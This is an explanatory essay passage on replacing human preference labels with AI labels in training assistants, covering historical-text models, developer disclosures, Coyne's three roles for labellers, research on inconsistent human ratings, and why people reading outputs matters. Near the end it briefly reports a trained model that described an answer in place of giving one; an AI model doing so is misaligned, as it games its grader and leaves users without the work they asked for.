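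Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of the answers entirely. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from text published between 1700 and 1913. For fine-tuning, they accepted an answer y built from a source passage p only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The historical base model then learned from these examples to write questions for other answers, much as in instruction backtranslation, and a language model selected 287,860 of the resulting pairs. Modern models therefore still influenced the questions and the selection.

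A clean test is difficult with these models. Both versions of talkie knew about events after 1930, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, because some later text got past the filters. Old text is also hard to learn from. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On a set of easy science questions, the base version of TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. If such a model is a poor assistant, the missing chatbot text may not be the reason. Comparing talkie with its modern twin doesn't isolate the effect of chatbot text either, because their training data differs in every kind of text written after 1930.

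A better experiment would train two base models on the same modern text, but remove everything written by chatbots from one copy. Each model would then label its own answers, using the same human-written requests and principles, and people would judge the resulting assistants. The difference between the two assistants would show how much the chatbot text contributed.

Until someone runs that experiment, the older experiments are the best evidence that chatbot text isn't necessary. The 2021 assistant prompt, Self-Instruct and Dromedary all used base models trained on text from before ChatGPT, so leaked ChatGPT conversations can't explain their success. Dromedary's later training did include a few examples from the Vicuna project, however. These assistants were also weak by current standards, so they don't show whether a modern assistant could be built the same way.

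### What developers disclose

Published training recipes have moved towards model-generated data. In 2023, Meta used about 3 million human preference labels to train Llama 2, including those from public datasets. A year later, Nvidia aligned Nemotron-4 340B mostly with synthetic data. More recently, DeepSeek used its own model's labels to train R1 for helpfulness, and Moonshot had Kimi K2 grade its own answers.

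According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI has replaced human work more in some parts of training than in others. Stronger models now write most demonstrations, because they produce better answers than most people can at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The picture for preference labels is mixed. In evaluations, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers.

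Open projects differ in how they use preference data. Lambert's textbook lists Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, from the research institute Ai2, among the projects that used direct preference optimisation. Tülu 3 also relied on synthetic data for mathematics, code and instruction-following. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models combined AI feedback with human preference labels bought from Scale AI. These projects don't show which balance of AI and human labels works best, and Lambert knows of no study that has compared the two across a broad range of tasks. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

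Human judgement can also enter through the criteria a model uses to review its own work. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor had a model check attempted solutions against a list of common bugs. When the check found a bug, the reviewing model inserted a hint, and training moved Composer 2.5 towards what it would have written with the hint. This form of context distillation needs no preference labels, but somebody has to decide which bugs belong on the list.

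According to the textbook, the leading companies' methods are more opaque than the research literature, and these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is indirect evidence that human labels remain useful to them, because AI labels are much cheaper. It also gives them a reason not to publish how many human labels they use. Anthropic, for example, uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. In the original version of that method, people supplied all the helpfulness labels, but it isn't clear from the name alone which labels they supply now.

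### Three roles for a label

Whether a model can replace human labellers depends partly on the labellers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Labellers may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or a community's views. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

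InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose labellers partly because the labellers agreed with them. Coyne classifies Anthropic's first RLHF project as evidence. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. "Jury learning" is an example of authority, in which a developer chooses which groups' views should determine a model's verdict, and in what proportion.

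How disagreement should be handled depends on the labellers' role. If they only extend the developers' judgement, the developers can overrule them or remove those who disagree too often, but doing the same to a representative sample would defeat its purpose. Agreement between labellers is a sensible quality check when a question has a correct answer, but a poor one when the aim is to record a range of opinion.

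Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to AI labels.

| Question | Recommended role | What an AI label can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension | The developers' stated taste, applied to new answers |
| Is this advice on a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | A fallible opinion, useful if someone has measured its accuracy |
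| Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | A prediction of what people would answer |
| Should the assistant say who won a disputed election, or decline? | Authority | The application of a rule chosen by people with the standing to choose it |

AI labels are best suited to extending human judgement to more examples. Developers can state what they want, check a sample of labels and change the instructions when they disagree, as OpenAI did with its rules for refusals.

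People who use AI labels as evidence usually don't make clear enough what the labels measure. Suppose that 60% of people find a joke offensive, and a labelling model is 95% sure that they are a majority. A soft label should be 0.60 if it represents the community's views, but 0.95 if it represents confidence in the majority verdict. The probabilities that a model gives to the letters A and B don't show which of these they measure. A developer who wants labels that represent the community's views has to ask for them explicitly and compare the results with a representative survey.

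Authority is the hardest for a model to supply. According to Coyne, a group of labellers has authority only if it is random or representative and the developers have agreed to let it decide. A language model is not a member of the public. It might predict a representative group's votes very accurately, but that would not give it the group's authority, just as an accurate opinion poll cannot replace an election. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a variation on Anthropic's method, the principles come from an outside group chosen for qualities such as representativeness. The model then only applies that group's judgement to particular answers.

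Coyne describes ordinary Constitutional AI as a mixture. The developers' choice of principles is extension, while the model applies those principles using evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean. Coyne considers the principles specific enough to encode some of the developers' preferences. This is less true of the many 2022 principles that were simply instructions to choose the less harmful answer.

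Coyne warns that a company may present its labels as expert evidence or public decisions while keeping most of the control, so that it seems less responsible for the results than it is. AI labels make this easier, because a company can say that a model applied a published constitution even though its own staff chose the principles, the prompt and the labelling model.

Coyne mainly proposes dividing labelling into separate questions, each with its own process. This would be expensive with human labels, but AI labels could make it affordable for the questions they suit. Somebody still has to decide how to combine the results, such as how much accuracy, if any, to give up for better style. Coyne notes that this decision could itself be a matter of extension, evidence or authority.

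### When there is no preference to record

All three roles depend on labels that reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labels often don't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

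The researchers looked for such responses in two datasets of human ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated assistants' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful requests were. The researchers compared scores that the same person gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the pairs from PRISM and 35.7% of those from PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

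The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so these figures don't mean that most human labels are meaningless. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is also stranger than choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in meaning. Across the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

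The inconsistency may also introduce bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistent judgements tend to be more permissive. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

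If people label inconsistently, their labels are a weaker standard for AI labels than the usual comparisons assume. A labelling model can't be expected to match a score that the same person would not give again. Correcting AI labels towards inconsistent human ones could also make an assistant more permissive without anyone deciding that it should be.

Written principles have the same problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues explicitly include the principles behind Constitutional AI. People who vote on a principle may have no settled view of it, may react to its wording, or may agree on the words but mean different things by them. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive. Each could apply their meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. The consequences are larger than for a single label because a principle is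 used to judge thousands of comparisons.

A developer can easily test whether labels depend on a principle's wording by rewording it without changing its meaning, having the model label the same pairs again, and checking whether many labels change. But a model can pass this test even if its labels don't reflect anyone's preference. For example, a labeller that always rates a greeting at 50 is consistent on a question about which people have no opinion. To learn what people mean by a principle, developers have to ask them to apply it to concrete answers and explain their choices.

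### Reading the answers before release

Human labelling also means that people read what the model writes, a benefit that label quality doesn't measure. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at least four answers to each of about 33,000 requests, so they saw more than 130,000 answers. When a model does the labelling, nobody may read any of the answers before release, a risk that Anthropic's researchers pointed out in their 2022 paper.

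Researchers in the checklist experiments noticed, by reading the answers, that their model was describing an answer instead of giving one. But which problems people are likely to find depends on how many answers they read. If a serious fault appears in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 400 answers has only a 33% chance of containing it, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A few hundred human labels may therefore be enough to measure a common bias but will often miss a rare failure. People can find a particular fault in fewer answers by writing hostile requests to provoke it, but only if somebody has thought of that fault.

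Labellers also need a way to report what they notice. A crowdworker who can only choose between A and B cannot report that both answers are bad in the same new way. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers a shared chat room where they could ask researchers about difficult cases. A developer who switches to AI labels can still get such reports by paying people to read a sample of answers and describe anything that seems wrong.
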